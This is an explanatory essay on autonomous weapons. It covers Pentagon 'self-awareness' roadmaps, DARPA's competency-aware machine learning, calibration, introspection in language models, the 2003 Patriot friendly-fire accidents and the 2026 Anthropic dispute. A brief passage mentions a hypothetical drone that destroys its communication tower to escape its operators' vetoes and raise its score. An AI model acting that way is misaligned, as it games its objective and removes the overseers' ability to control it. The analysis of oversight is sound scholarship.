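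"System self-awareness" is the last item on a list headed "Technology Trends (Evolving)", which covers machine perception, reasoning and intelligence, one of four research areas. The near-term items are modest, such as supervised learning from large sets of examples and recognising objects more slowly than real time. The far-term items before self-awareness are common-sense knowledge, learning through self-exploration and social interaction, shared cognition, and "behavioral stability through self-modification". Bornstein listed the area's goals on the previous slide, and self-awareness isn't among them.

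He didn't define the term, so readers have to infer its meaning from the other items in the list. Those items suggest functional self-awareness, because a machine that modifies itself and has to remain stable needs information about how it is behaving and whether the last change made things better or worse. The closest wording to a claim about minds is that perception and reasoning allow "entities to have existence, intent, relationships, and understanding in the battle space", but that is "relative to a mission". The slides don't describe any project to produce or detect experience.

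The research under way in 2015 was much more ordinary. A Navy team expected to improve recognition rates by 8 per cent. One Air Force team was developing an interface to let an operator direct several vehicles by "calling a play". Another was working towards a test in which three small drones would search for and track something without a user.

An Army project called Autonomous Squad Member was more relevant to adaptation. It had an early model meant to let a ground robot select new goals in situations nobody had anticipated. This is the fourth kind of adaptation, changing the goal itself, though the slides don't describe the robot as armed.

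Bornstein also listed unsolved problems, including how to assess the safety and performance of "systems that learn and alter behavior over time". That admission is better evidence about adaptive weapons than the item on self-awareness, because it shows that the people planning systems that would learn in use did not yet have an adequate way to test them.

### Whether later American documents kept the term

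Larry Schuette and Kris Kearns, who led the same group after Bornstein, also titled their slides *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, in 2017 and 2018 respectively. Neither presentation contains the word "self-awareness." This doesn't show that the Pentagon had given up on the idea, because Schuette's much shorter presentation left out all the lists of trends, though it kept the unsolved problem of assessing systems that learn.

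Kearns kept the goal of machines that change their behaviour as their knowledge of the battlefield changes. She also called for models that represent "machine agent capabilities". A machine that used such a model would have information about what it can and can't do, which is functional self-awareness. One of her slides lists continuous testing of autonomy "as it adapts in the field". The slide mixes priorities with achievements, but this was probably a priority, since she noted elsewhere that dedicated research on testing still received little money.

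The US Air Force published its own vision in two volumes called *Autonomous Horizons*, which emphasize situational awareness more than self-awareness. The first, from 2015, describes teams in which people and machines pass tasks and "situation awareness" back and forth. Shortly before its publication, Mica Endsley, then the Air Force's chief scientist, told reporters that there were "no plans" to remove people from the release of weapons, according to an Air & Space Forces Magazine article also titled *Autonomous Horizons*.

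The second volume of *Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019) lists situation awareness among the properties that would let people trust an autonomous system. The book also comes closer than the Pentagon slides to discussing consciousness. Its abbreviations include "multidomain situated consciousness" and "integrated information theory", a theory of how consciousness arises in physical systems. In *2023 Autonomous Horizons II, Part 1*, a video from the Air Force's research laboratory, Schmidt (2024) and three contributors to the book discuss definitions of intelligence, consciousness and qualia, the felt qualities of experience. The abbreviations and the discussion show an interest in consciousness, but they aren't claims that any Air Force system has experiences or will have them.

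The recommendations on flexibility matter more for targeting. Zacharias and colleagues want autonomous systems to be able to change their "task or goal" to suit the mission and the situation. They also want the systems to adapt how they carry out a task, quickly when circumstances change and over the long term through learning. In a weapon, this could include learning after activation and changing the target profile. But the recommendations cover autonomous systems in general, and the book carries a disclaimer that its opinions are not official policy.

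### Ahmed's self-aware robot army

In *The Pentagon is building a ‘self-aware’ killer robot army*, Ahmed quotes Bornstein's five far-term items accurately, but he wrongly treats a list of possible research developments as the specification of a weapon the Pentagon was already building.

| Ahmed's account | What Bornstein's slides contain |
|---|---|
| Human-machine collaboration and the teaming of autonomous systems are "two types of weapon systems" | They are two of the four research areas |
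| In the near term, machines will be able to "evolve behaviors over time" | The goal is to develop methods for this, with no date |
| Self-aware weapons will include ground convoys and "smart munitions" | Self-awareness belongs to a different research area, and the convoys come under logistics, near firefighting aboard ships |
| A self-aware weapon needs to plan its own actions with an internal model | Planning with an internal model is a "hard problem", with no link to self-awareness |

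For the claim about evolving behaviours, Ahmed used an ellipsis to join parts of two separate goals from the slides. The combined sentence describes a machine that changes its behaviour according to its mission and its commander's intent. In the slides, the goal that mentions mission and intent is about a shared understanding of the battlefield, and the words about changing behaviour come from the other goal.

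The article's subtitle goes further, claiming that autonomous weapons will kill people based on tweets, blogs and Instagram. Ahmed draws this from a separate Pentagon presentation on human systems. The passages he quotes describe software that analyses social media to forecast threats, inform commanders and alert soldiers. Such software could influence whom an army attacks, but none of the passages describes a weapon using posts to choose its own targets.

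Ahmed also accuses Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, of lying when he said that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to a machine. The slides don't prove this, since funding research on autonomy is different from deciding to let a machine kill. But Work's statement was firmer than the Pentagon's rules. As Ahmed points out, a 2012 directive allowed senior officials to approve autonomous weapons outside its standard categories. Work himself had said that a rival more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider.

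Ahmed's best evidence is the Army robot that could select its own goals, because that project was actually under way. He treats it as part of the self-aware army, but the robot wouldn't need to be self-aware to select goals. It would need a rule for when to switch goals, and if anyone armed the robot, that rule would help determine whom it attacked.

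## Research on machines that estimate their own competence

In January 2019, four years after Bornstein listed "system self-awareness" as a distant trend, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced the Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme to fund research on a narrow version of it. The call for proposals, *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, asks for learning systems that are "self-aware of competency", meaning that they would estimate how well they will do a task under given conditions and report this in a form that people understand. This functional self-awareness is specific enough to test, unlike the item on Bornstein's slide.

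### What a system was meant to report

A learning system can perform well in familiar conditions and give its user no warning when conditions become unfamiliar. DARPA thought this wasted operators' time, because they had to keep watching machines that might not need supervision. It wanted a system to record the conditions it had operated in and summarise its own behaviour as simple rules, such as driving slowly on dirt roads. The system would then use the record and the rules to produce short statements of its expected performance.

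In DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), Jiangying Zhou, the programme's manager, gave the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car reports that it can tell people from objects in such weather with 90 per cent accuracy and has done the task more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99 per cent accuracy but has done the task fewer than 100 times.

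The passenger should take the more accurate car, even though it has less experience, provided that tonight's rain resembles the rain in its record. If that car was right 98 times out of 99, the usual 95 per cent margin of error still puts its true accuracy above about 94 per cent, while the other car's is probably below 92 per cent. It is harder to tell whether tonight's rain is similar enough, and neither car's statement covers that.

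DARPA awarded four main contracts worth $20.9 million in total, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*. One went to BAE Systems, whose software, MindfuL, audits another model from outside. BAE Systems' *MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust* (2020) includes a sample warning about a system that has navigated obstacles in rain only 100 times, with 80 per cent accuracy. The warning ends "manual override recommended", which requires a person who can take over. A drone without a radio link cannot warn anyone, so an estimate of its own competence is useful only if it changes what the drone does.

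### Whether a stated confidence can be believed

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a recogniser makes 100 identifications at 90 per cent confidence and 60 of them are right, there is a gap of 30 percentage points. To summarise a whole test, developers sort the identifications into bands by confidence, find the gap in each band and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more cases. The result is the expected calibration error:

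$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\,\bigr|$$

Here N is the total number of identifications, $n_b$ is the number in band b, acc(b) is the share of those that were right, and conf(b) is their average stated confidence.

If the same recogniser also makes 300 identifications at 60 per cent confidence, and 171 of them (57 per cent) are right, its expected calibration error is a quarter of 30 plus three quarters of 3, or just under 10 points. But a weapon with a threshold of 0.8 would attack only objects in the upper band, where the error is 30 points, so the average understates the error in the identifications the weapon would act on.

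A well-calibrated model can be useless. If one object in a hundred is a target, a recogniser that gave every object a 1 per cent chance of being one would have no calibration error, but it couldn't distinguish targets from other objects.

Developers can often improve calibration with little computation by dividing all of a model's raw scores by one number before turning them into probabilities. In the Navy's sonar example, dividing the scores by 2 would lower the probability of "ship" from 74 to 58 per cent and raise "plane" from 24 to 33. The model's answer would still be wrong, but the probability assigned to it would be more appropriate. To choose the number, developers need labelled examples from the conditions in which they will use the model. A weapon that updated its own recogniser would need a new number, and new labels, after every substantial update.

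Calibration can fail even if every object looks exactly as it did in training, because targets may be rarer than they were then. If developers had calibrated the recogniser from the earlier example in a setting where one object in ten was a target, its confidence in an alarm would be about 84 per cent. Where one object in a hundred is a target, only about 32 per cent of alarms would be correct, so that confidence would be 52 points too high.

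### Why a model can be sure about something it has never seen

A standard recogniser divides all the probability among its labels. If its only labels are "ship", "plane" and "seafloor", it has to classify a shopping trolley as one of them. Developers can add a "none of these" label, but that label needs training examples too, and they can't collect examples of everything.

Training also teaches a model where to draw the line between its labels, and its confidence tends to grow with distance from that line. In a much simplified case, a recogniser might measure one feature x, say how long and straight the most prominent line in the image is, and compute the probability of "tank" as

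$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x}}$$

Suppose the tanks in the training images had values of x between 1 and 2, which give confidences of 88 to 98 per cent. A long irrigation pipe on a trailer might have a value of 5. The recogniser would be more than 99.99 per cent confident that the pipe is a tank, although its training images included no pipes. Real recognisers combine many thousands of features, but they can make the same mistake, as when software assigned over 99 per cent confidence to the unrecognisable images.

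The recogniser's confidence therefore does not reliably show when an input is unfamiliar, so engineers usually add a separate check. One example is the tool that compares the Navy's new images with those from training. The first release of MindfuL compared whole environments in this way. DARPA funded related work in a programme on "open-world novelty", which *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) lists alongside CAML.

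### What happened when the obstacles changed

*Towards Trust and Transparency in Deep Learning Systems through Behavior Introspection* (Allen, 2021) describes a test of one such auditor, MindfuL. Julia Filiberti Allen, who led BAE's CAML project, and her team used a simulated ground robot whose recogniser judged from camera images whether an obstacle blocked the way. MindfuL reduced each image to a mixture of recurring visual themes, some of which roughly matched features such as darkness or a particular kind of wall. A second network used this mixture and the recogniser's answer to predict whether the answer was right.

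The recogniser was right on 96 per cent of the training images, and in 98.8 per cent of cases MindfuL correctly predicted whether the recogniser was right. When the team tried a different set of obstacles, some of them new, the recogniser's accuracy fell to 69 per cent and MindfuL's to 68 per cent.

Allen calls this result encouraging because it beats the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss. That comparison is too easy, because an auditor that ignored the images and always predicted "right" would have scored 69 per cent. The auditor also got worse when the recogniser did, which is when the user needed the auditor most.

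The auditor might still have been of some use, because accuracy alone doesn't show which mistakes it made. If the recogniser got 31 of 100 images wrong, an auditor could score 68 per cent by catching 15 of those errors and wrongly doubting 16 correct answers. A user who trusted only the answers it approved would then be right 77 per cent of the time instead of 69, which is better but still a weak basis for an attack.

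Later results look much better. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes a version from the programme's second year, for a simulated self-driving car in rain, snow, dusk and darkness. It also grouped the recogniser's internal activity into "strategies". If a pattern that normally appeared only in sunshine turned up at night, the recogniser was probably handling the image wrongly.

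The system identified more than 95 per cent of the conditions that affected performance and predicted the recogniser's strategy correctly 90 per cent of the time. BAE also scored the system's performance estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. A prediction of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The result, expressed as a percentage, was 80 per cent for coarse summaries of the conditions and 99 per cent for detailed ones.

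Planer and Sierchio measured the recogniser's competence on its training data and don't mention a test with new obstacles. Their figures are therefore more comparable to Allen's 98.8 per cent than to her 68 per cent, and don't show that the team solved the problem she found.

### Other signals a machine can use

SRI International, another of the four contractors, looked for signs of competence in the way an agent makes decisions. Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022), in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that commands troops in the video game StarCraft II. They based its confidence on the entropy of its choices, the same measure that some methods of test-time adaptation reduce:

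$$C = 1 - 2\,\frac{\text{entropy}}{\log n}$$

Here n is the number of possible actions. An agent that gives every action the same probability scores −1, and one that always picks the same action in a given situation scores 1. The score measures how decisive the agent is, so an agent that consistently made the same bad decision would still have nearly perfect confidence.

Another of SRI's measures compares the reward the agent receives with the reward it predicted, which could reveal that something has changed. This works in StarCraft because the game provides a score, but a weapon in the field would have no score, for the same reason that it has no labels.

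Allen tested a different internal signal, the steadiness of the network's activity, in an agent that chased a target in a simple simulation. The activity tended to be steadier in games the agent won, and the agent won every game above a certain level of steadiness. But it also won every game in one group where the activity was unsteady. Allen needed data from the whole game to calculate steadiness, so the agent could not have used the measure while playing.

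Conlon's group had more success using surprise to decide when a robot should reassess its chances. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) describes a simulated robot that delivers cargo across a grid with craters and dust. Before setting out, the robot simulates the trip to each of three destinations and picks the one it is most likely to reach. On the way, it compares what it senses with what it predicted by calculating a surprise index, which is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. If the index drops below 0.05, the robot runs its simulations again and may change destination.

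Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.60 to seeing no craters, 0.25 to one, 0.11 to two, 0.03 to three and 0.01 to four. If it sees one crater, the probabilities of the less likely outcomes add up to 0.15, so it carries on. If it sees two, they add up to 0.04, so it reassesses.

In 100 attempts per condition, robots that reassessed made significantly more deliveries than robots that chose only at the start when obstacles moved during the trip, but there was no difference when the obstacles stayed put. This result supports re-planning, which required no learning during the mission. However, the robot's internal simulation matched the test environment and its rules of movement except for the new obstacles, and a weapon would have no such copy of a battlefield.

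### What became of the programme

DARPA planned three years of research followed by a year of demonstrations on military platforms. BAE expected to show its system on prototype hardware as early as 2020. Charles River Analytics, which worked on a smaller project under CAML, found that it could work out an agent's strategies just by watching its behaviour, such as whether the agent stayed well away from obstacles on slippery ground. The company's *Scientists Teach Artificial Intelligence Agents to Know Their Own Strengths* describes a plan to move from simulators to an outdoor robot.

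The detailed results that BAE and SRI published come from simulations and a video game. A university grant under the programme ended in November 2022, according to Arizona Board of Regents' *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) project*, and DARPA's *CAML* now describes the programme as complete without reporting any results. BAE wrote in 2022 that it was extending its approach to the control of drone swarms, but the public record doesn't connect CAML to any weapon in use.

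### What language models can report about themselves

Language models can describe their own states in words, which image recognisers can't. But they have learned from human writing, which is full of people describing their thoughts, so a fluent description may be unrelated to what is happening inside the model.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoids this problem by altering the model's internal state. Jack Lindsey is a researcher at Anthropic, which first published the work in October 2025. As a model processes text, it produces large sets of internal numbers called activations. Lindsey identified patterns of activations that represent known concepts and added them while the model was working. Because he knew which concept he had added, he could check the model's reports about its own state against it.

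Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the interference and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials, and that less capable models did much worse. Lindsey told Transformer that the models had developed this ability without being trained for it.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open-source models. They confirmed that models can detect an anomaly, but found that they may not reliably identify what it is. The ability therefore seems closer to detecting that something is unusual than to observing particular thoughts.

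Both results concern whether information about a model's state affects what it reports. This is functional self-awareness, which doesn't require experience. Neither result shows that a model is conscious, and Anthropic doesn't claim that either does. Axios' *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* (2025) reports that Lindsey avoids the term "self-awareness" because of its science-fiction associations.

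A general alarm is roughly what a weapon would need to hold fire, since the weapon wouldn't have to identify the problem. But the alarm in these experiments responds to something that researchers inserted into the model. A decoy tank involves no such insertion, and the recogniser processes its image just as it would process a real tank's. Even a perfect report of the recogniser's internal state would show only that it is representing a tank. To find the mistake, the system needs information about the outside world.

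### What it would take to decline an attack

The main practical benefit of a good confidence estimate is that a weapon could decline to attack when it is unsure. Suppose someone has judged that a wrong attack does H units of harm and a right one brings B units of benefit. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the probability p of being right satisfies

$$p > \frac{H}{H + B}$$

If a wrong attack is nine times as bad as a right one is good, the weapon should attack only when it is more than 90 per cent confident that the attack is right. This rule works only if the weapon's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the weapon is right. A weapon that reported 95 per cent confidence but was right 60 per cent of the time would appear to follow the rule while doing 3.6 units of harm for every 0.6 units of benefit.

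The earlier example can illustrate what declining could achieve. Suppose a separate check approves 80 per cent of the recogniser's correct alarms and 10 per cent of the false ones. When snow adds 297 false alarms, the check may still reject 90 per cent of them, or the snow may impair the check too, so that it approves 80 per cent of them.

| Conditions and check | Targets approved | Wrong objects approved | Share right |
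|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, no check | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Normal, with the check | 76 | 20 | 79% |
| Snow, no check | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Snow, check still works | 76 | 50 | 60% |
| Snow, check fooled too | 76 | 257 | 23% |

These rates are invented, but Allen's result suggests that the last row should be taken seriously. If the check and the recogniser learned from the same images, the check may be least reliable in the conditions the designers added it to handle.

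A weapon can also decline too often. Conlon's robot loses only some computing time when it reassesses unnecessarily, but if a drone broke off its mission at every surprise, a false alarm would end the mission. If the check had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the drone ran it 60 times per mission, with independent results, the drone would complete only about 5 per cent of its missions in conditions where nothing was wrong. Designers would be under pressure to make the check less sensitive, which would cause it to miss more real changes.

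### What a good estimate would leave undecided

The rule for declining needs H and B as well as p, and a machine can't determine H or B by estimating its own competence. H, the harm of hitting the wrong object, depends on who is nearby and what the object is for. People have to decide how much those things count. A weapon that used one fixed value for H would treat a wrong attack on an empty trailer the same as one on a bus.

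A better confidence estimate also doesn't make an attack lawful. A drone might correctly identify a military truck with 99 per cent confidence while the truck is carrying wounded soldiers. Better calibration wouldn't have protected the people in Zaporizhzhia either if the software had correctly recognised a propane tank.

An estimate of competence can't show that the goal is right. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) defines competence by standards that an outside evaluator sets. One of its indicators estimates how likely a machine's outcome is to exceed a required level. If the imaginary drone in Hamilton's story had needed a score above 90 points, destroying the communication tower would have raised that estimate, because the drone could earn only 70 by obeying the vetoes.

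Israelsen and colleagues include alignment with the user's intent among five factors that a machine should assess. They worked out detailed calculations for only two, the likely outcome and the quality of the machine's planning. They say the other three, including alignment, pose fundamental problems for anyone who tries to compute them.

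## The Patriot missile accidents of 2003 and the limits of supervision

If a weapon can't fully assess its own reliability, people have to do it. In the 2003 Iraq war, this was the job of the soldiers supervising Patriot, an American system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. Under their supervision, it shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen in all.

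Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, it can't fire until an operator authorises the attack. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon under the American definition. In both modes, the software uses rules that engineers wrote beforehand to classify what the radar detects, and it does not learn from those detections.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s, thought this mode unsuitable for the lower, more crowded airspace that Patriot defends. The Army at first told crews not to use it, but came to rely on it after using Patriot against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

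### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars much as the Harpy does, was coming straight at them. The Patriot system sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) radio query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew launched an interceptor, which killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

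This sequence comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry. The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different parts of the sequence, but the difference matters because the inquiry thought Patriot would probably have reclassified the track if the crew had waited for the Tornado's path to change.

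It is also unclear what part the crew played when it "launched" the interceptor, because the British summary doesn't give the operating mode. Hawley writes that units kept Patriot in automatic mode after the accident, so this battery may already have been in that mode. If so, the crew would only have had to let the launch go ahead.

US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed IFF and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, several of them unrelated to the aircraft.

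One factor was the classification rule, which was very broad because engineers had based it on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The software applied the rule correctly, but the Tornado, a friendly jet on its way home, matched it when the jet began to descend. The inquiry thought the rule should have covered only the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, and some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. The airmen didn't know they needed to follow the procedures for returning without IFF. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, though those codes might not have helped if the Tornado's whole IFF unit had lost power.

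The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the air traffic around them. Their training had covered missile threats in general but not focused on recognising false alarms.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before the system fired. They left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher to ready.

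On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the findings of Central Command's investigators. One Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and its command centre also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery reported a missile too and concluded that it was the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered the launch of two interceptors.

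Hawley writes that there was no Iraqi missile and that radar interference had produced a false track. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, Patriot radars close together that tracked the same aircraft could generate such "ghost tracks". If so, the second battery's report was not independent confirmation, because the same interference could have produced false tracks on both radars.

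Hawley's account also differs on the order to fire. He says the officer in charge at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The officer either didn't know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and found White's jet. If Hawley is right, the extra human step failed because the officer didn't realise the order would cause a launch, and nobody deliberately decided to fire at that moment.

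An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight, a judgment Hawley considers hindsight. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. False targets were a known problem, but according to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), Patriot's training simulators did not prepare crews for them.

### A low error rate among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, compared the accidents with the amount of air traffic. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the war. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft.

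That is only one wrong engagement for every 20,500 friendly sorties, but 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements were wrong because missiles were so rare, like the targets among the 10,000 objects in the earlier example. To reduce that share to 1 per cent with nine missiles, Patriot could have made only one such mistake in about 450,000 sorties.

If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2 per cent of its engagements. The Defense Science Board similarly said that largely automatic operation, with crews who trusted the software, would be needed against heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to this war.

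### Why a veto may not be supervision

Automation bias is unwarranted reliance on an automated system. People stop monitoring it closely, or they accept its recommendation when other evidence should make them doubt it. Hawley applies the term to the Patriot crews, but he doesn't think they were unusually careless, since they did what their Army training and commanders had taught them to do, which was to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question.

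The work encourages this bias. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A crew member who has seen thousands of correct tracks has little reason to suspect the next one. People who have been watching passively for hours are also slow to work out what is happening when something does look odd.

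Hawley distinguishes between nominal and effective supervision. Supervision is nominal if a person sits at the controls and can intervene but in practice accepts whatever the machine recommends. It is effective if the soldiers actually make the decisions. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automatic in practice. *Controlling armed robots* draws the same contrast between human control and "the illusion of control".

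A veto improves a system only if people reject a larger share of its wrong alarms than of its right ones. If the operators had rejected one in ten of Patriot's alarms at random, about 82 per cent of the remaining engagements would still have been correct on average, and some real missiles would have got through. To do better, a crew needs information that the software lacks or has misread. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little such information, because their screen showed the software's conclusion and their link to the wider air picture was poor.

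The AI Incident Database reproduces an eyewitness account of officers in a Patriot command post staring at their screens when a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" He apparently knew something about the display that they didn't. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the crew lacked knowledge as well as time.

Later tests support this. The Army rewrote Patriot's software after the war and tested it with a new coordination centre meant to give commanders a better picture of the situation. Hawley, who took part in the evaluation, reported that friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent". The soldiers in the test had received inadequate training, so the results don't show how good the software was. Ten years later, he wrote that such errors still occurred when tests departed from the script. He gives no error counts,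 and he was not a neutral observer, since he had been warning the Army about automatic mode since 1992. But the Defense Science Board also concluded that operators needed more control, along with new displays and training.

### The comparison with human error

Defenders of automation can reply that ballistic missiles leave no time to deliberate. Hawley agrees that a crew could not keep up with a large salvo if it had to approve every shot. Patriot's record against missiles in 2003 also supports the defenders. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and the incoming missiles did no damage. In 1991, a timing error in Patriot's software had kept it from intercepting a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia.

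Taking the firing decision away from the battery can also be dangerous. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a battery to get permission first. The rule did no harm only because Iraq happened to fire no more of them.

The argument that crews have too little time to check a target is much stronger for a salvo than for a single unexplained track. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado faced one apparent missile and, by the British estimate, had a minute to decide. Waiting would still have been risky, because a real anti-radiation missile might have killed them. A better-informed crew could have judged that risk, but this one had learned to fire early.

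The other reply is that people without such automation also kill their own side. In 1994, American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people, an incident reviewed for Congress in Office of Special Investigations (1997). The Select Committee on Public Accounts' *Twenty-First Report* lists two mistakes that together killed as many people as the Patriot accidents of the same weeks. A British tank fired on another British tank and killed two soldiers, and an American A-10 attack aircraft hit a British vehicle and killed one.

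The comparison is fair, but these cases don't provide an error rate. Calculating one would require knowing how often tank crews and pilots met friendly forces and correctly held fire. Their work also differs from a Patriot crew's. A better test would give the same radar tracks to well-trained crews in semi-automatic mode and to Patriot in automatic mode, then count the friendly aircraft each hit and the missiles each missed.

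Human error can also be hard to distinguish from machine error. In 1988, the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. *Machine Failing* reports that the display had no indicator for how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, although an engineer had fought to include one. The crew had to compare successive altitudes themselves during a battle. *Meaning-less Human Control* discusses this case alongside the Patriot accidents and the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020.

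### Which remedies would survive a changing recogniser

Because Patriot's rules stayed the same between the accident and the investigation, investigators could identify which rule the Tornado had matched and recommend a change. If a weapon keeps learning after activation, investigators would need a copy of its model from the moment the weapon fired. A battery on the ground could store that copy, but a one-way drone would usually destroy it.

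Some of the remedies people proposed or adopted after 2003 depend on the recogniser staying the same, and others don't.

| Remedy | If the recogniser changes in the field |
|---|---|
| Cockpit warnings for every kind of IFF failure | Still useful, if a friendly reply always blocks an attack |
| Safe corridors for returning aircraft | Still useful, if separate, fixed software enforces them |
| Narrower rules for what counts as a missile | Further learning could widen them again |
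| Corrected software and a new test | The test results apply only to the version tested |
| Teaching crews when the system makes mistakes | The crews' experience may no longer apply |

Crew training is probably the most serious loss. Hawley's main advice is that crews should learn through experience when to trust a system and when to check it. That takes a long time even when the system behaves consistently. If the recogniser changes every few days, what a crew has learned about its weaknesses may already be out of date.

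Learning might have prevented some mistakes, though. Each of the thousands of coalition jets that landed safely was a reliable example of a friendly aircraft. People could have used these flights to retrain a recogniser, or the system could have used them only to become more reluctant to fire. But the Tornado was lost early in the war, before there were many such examples, and the examples would have been less relevant to a ghost track.

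Keeping the software fixed also didn't guarantee that anyone would correct its faults. IFF had performed badly in many training exercises before the war, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it properly. Engineers already had a patch for the 1991 timing error but hadn't made it a priority. Still, once the Army corrects a fault in shared software, it can install the same correction in every battery. If each battery's recogniser had learned in different airspace, each could have different faults, and a correction for one might not work for another.

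## The 2026 dispute over frontier AI in fully autonomous weapons

Engineers wrote Patriot's rules, so investigators could find the one that the Tornado had matched. Frontier AI models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, contain no such list of rules. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the US military use them in fully autonomous weapons, and the military moved to shut the company out of its contracts.

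President Trump renamed the Department of Defense the Department of War, as TechRadar notes. Anthropic uses the new name, but much of the press still uses the old one.

### What each side wanted

Claude was already running on the government's classified networks. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that national security agencies used it for work including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He added that the contracts had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic enforced these limits through contract terms and safeguards inside the models.

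The department wanted both limits removed and would only sign with companies that accepted "any lawful use". Pete Hegseth, the secretary, gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February to agree. Amodei wrote that the department had threatened to drop Claude, to label the company a "supply chain risk", or to use the Defense Production Act to force the limits' removal. He pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, because one implies that Claude is dangerous and the other that it is essential. The department sent new contract language, but Anthropic said it "made virtually no progress" on either use, Fortune reports. Amodei refused the demand on 26 February.

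"Any lawful use" would have meant that the law, rather than the supplier, set the limits. For weapons, those limits are fairly loose because US policy doesn't require a human in the loop.

### What Anthropic claimed about reliability

Amodei wrote that "today, frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that without proper oversight such weapons can't be relied on to exercise the judgment that trained soldiers show, and that the necessary guardrails don't exist yet. But he called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital, and wrote that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability, but the department had not accepted. Amodei also objected to mass domestic surveillance, which he called incompatible with democratic values.

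Amodei's reliability claim didn't include an error rate or a test that a model would have to pass, so it is hard to tell what result would change the company's answer. An Anthropic spokesman repeated the claim almost word for word in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, although the company had released several new models by then.

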